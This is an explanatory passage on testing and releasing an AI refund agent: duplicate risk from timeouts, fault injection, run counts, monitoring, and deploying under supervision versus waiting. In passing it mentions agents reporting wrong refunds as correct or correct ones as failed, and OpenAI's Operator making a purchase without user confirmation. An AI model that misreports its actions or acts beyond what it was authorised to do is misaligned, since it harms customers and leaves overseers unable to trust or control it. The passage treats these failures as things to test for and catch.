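The estimate assumes that real faults resemble the benchmark's mix, and it changes greatly if they don't. In LIMBO, the frontier models caused duplicates in 0.5% of cases when only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was late. At these rates, if 90 of the company's 100 ambiguous writes are lost replies and 10 are late requests, there would be about 6 duplicates a day without keys. If the proportions are reversed, there would be about 50. The company can find its own mix by checking what happened to each request in a few hundred past timeouts.

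A small pilot would take a long time to measure the duplicate rate. With 1% of the traffic, the agents would have one ambiguous write a day. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4% of these lead to duplicates, the company would need 74 of them in a row without one, since

$$0.96^{74} \approx 0.05$$

Observing 74 timeouts in normal use takes about two and a half months, but the company can cause that many in a sandbox in an afternoon. It can also include more late requests than the service normally produces, then weight the results by the real proportions.

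### A procedure for release

For the refund agent, testing could go like this:

1. **List the unknowns.** For each tool, someone writes down what the description leaves out, such as the unit of an amount, the meaning of an error and whether a call is safe to repeat. The agent can help, but it may miss gaps. On HiL-Bench, Scale AI's test of whether agents notice missing information and ask about it, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and the best model 79.7.
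2. **Settle them in a sandbox.** A tester makes small refunds in a test account and corrects the description. The agent then attempts each common task several times, including in the words customers really use, with typos and abbreviations.
3. **Inject the faults the service produces.** A timeout needs at least four versions: the refund never happens, it happens but the reply is lost, it happens two minutes later, or it happens twice. The test should also include quiet failures, such as an order list with half of the orders missing.
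4. **Compare the effects with the report.** The tester counts the refunds in the payment records and reads what the agent told the customer. The worst result is a wrong refund that the agent reports as correct. A correct refund that it reports as failed is also dangerous, because somebody may make it again.
5. **Limit the first release.** The agent starts with small refunds for a small share of customers, and the company decides in advance how many errors will stop the trial.
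6. **Test again after any change.** A new model, prompt, harness or tool version can undo earlier results. Saved tasks and faults make it possible to repeat the same test.

A company has to decide how many test runs are enough. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. So 300 perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrong writes a day for an agent that makes 100,000. Repeating one easy task 300 times wouldn't measure the agent's reliability on others. Testing can reveal that an agent isn't ready, but it can rarely prove that its error rate is low enough for a large operator.

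The company therefore has to keep checking after release, and random review is a poor way to find duplicates. If 28 of 100,000 writes are duplicates, a reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of them will find one on about one day in four. A far better method is for the harness to flag the 100 writes with an unknown outcome and for a person to check those, which takes five hours at three minutes each. A program should also compare all refunds with customers' returns to catch duplicates that caused no error.

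### Deploying now or waiting

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without a person. They note that coding assistants became widely used despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. Often nobody does this for a customer-service agent. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable working alone. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to full use, though they don't say what the scores should be.

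The best argument for deploying under supervision now is that some unknowns appear only in real use. No sandbox would have contained the finance department's unwritten rule about ticket numbers. The company also learns which faults its services produce and how customers phrase their requests, and it gets useful work done in the meantime. If the agent only drafts the refund and an employee sends it, most mistakes take a few minutes to fix.

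The case for waiting depends on how well that supervision works. As with any approval step, the employee may stop reading carefully or rely on the same wrong tool description as the agent. A reviewer also can't catch some harm in time to prevent it. Rabanser and colleagues list agents that failed after their makers had judged them capable, including OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A company that waits a few months will probably also get a better model for the same price.

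Even the best agent can't guarantee that a late request leads to exactly one refund if the payment tool doesn't accept idempotency keys. The company can have the agent look up orders and draft refunds right away, while an employee sends the money. It can let the agent make payments by itself once the tool accepts keys and the agent has passed the tests with late requests.
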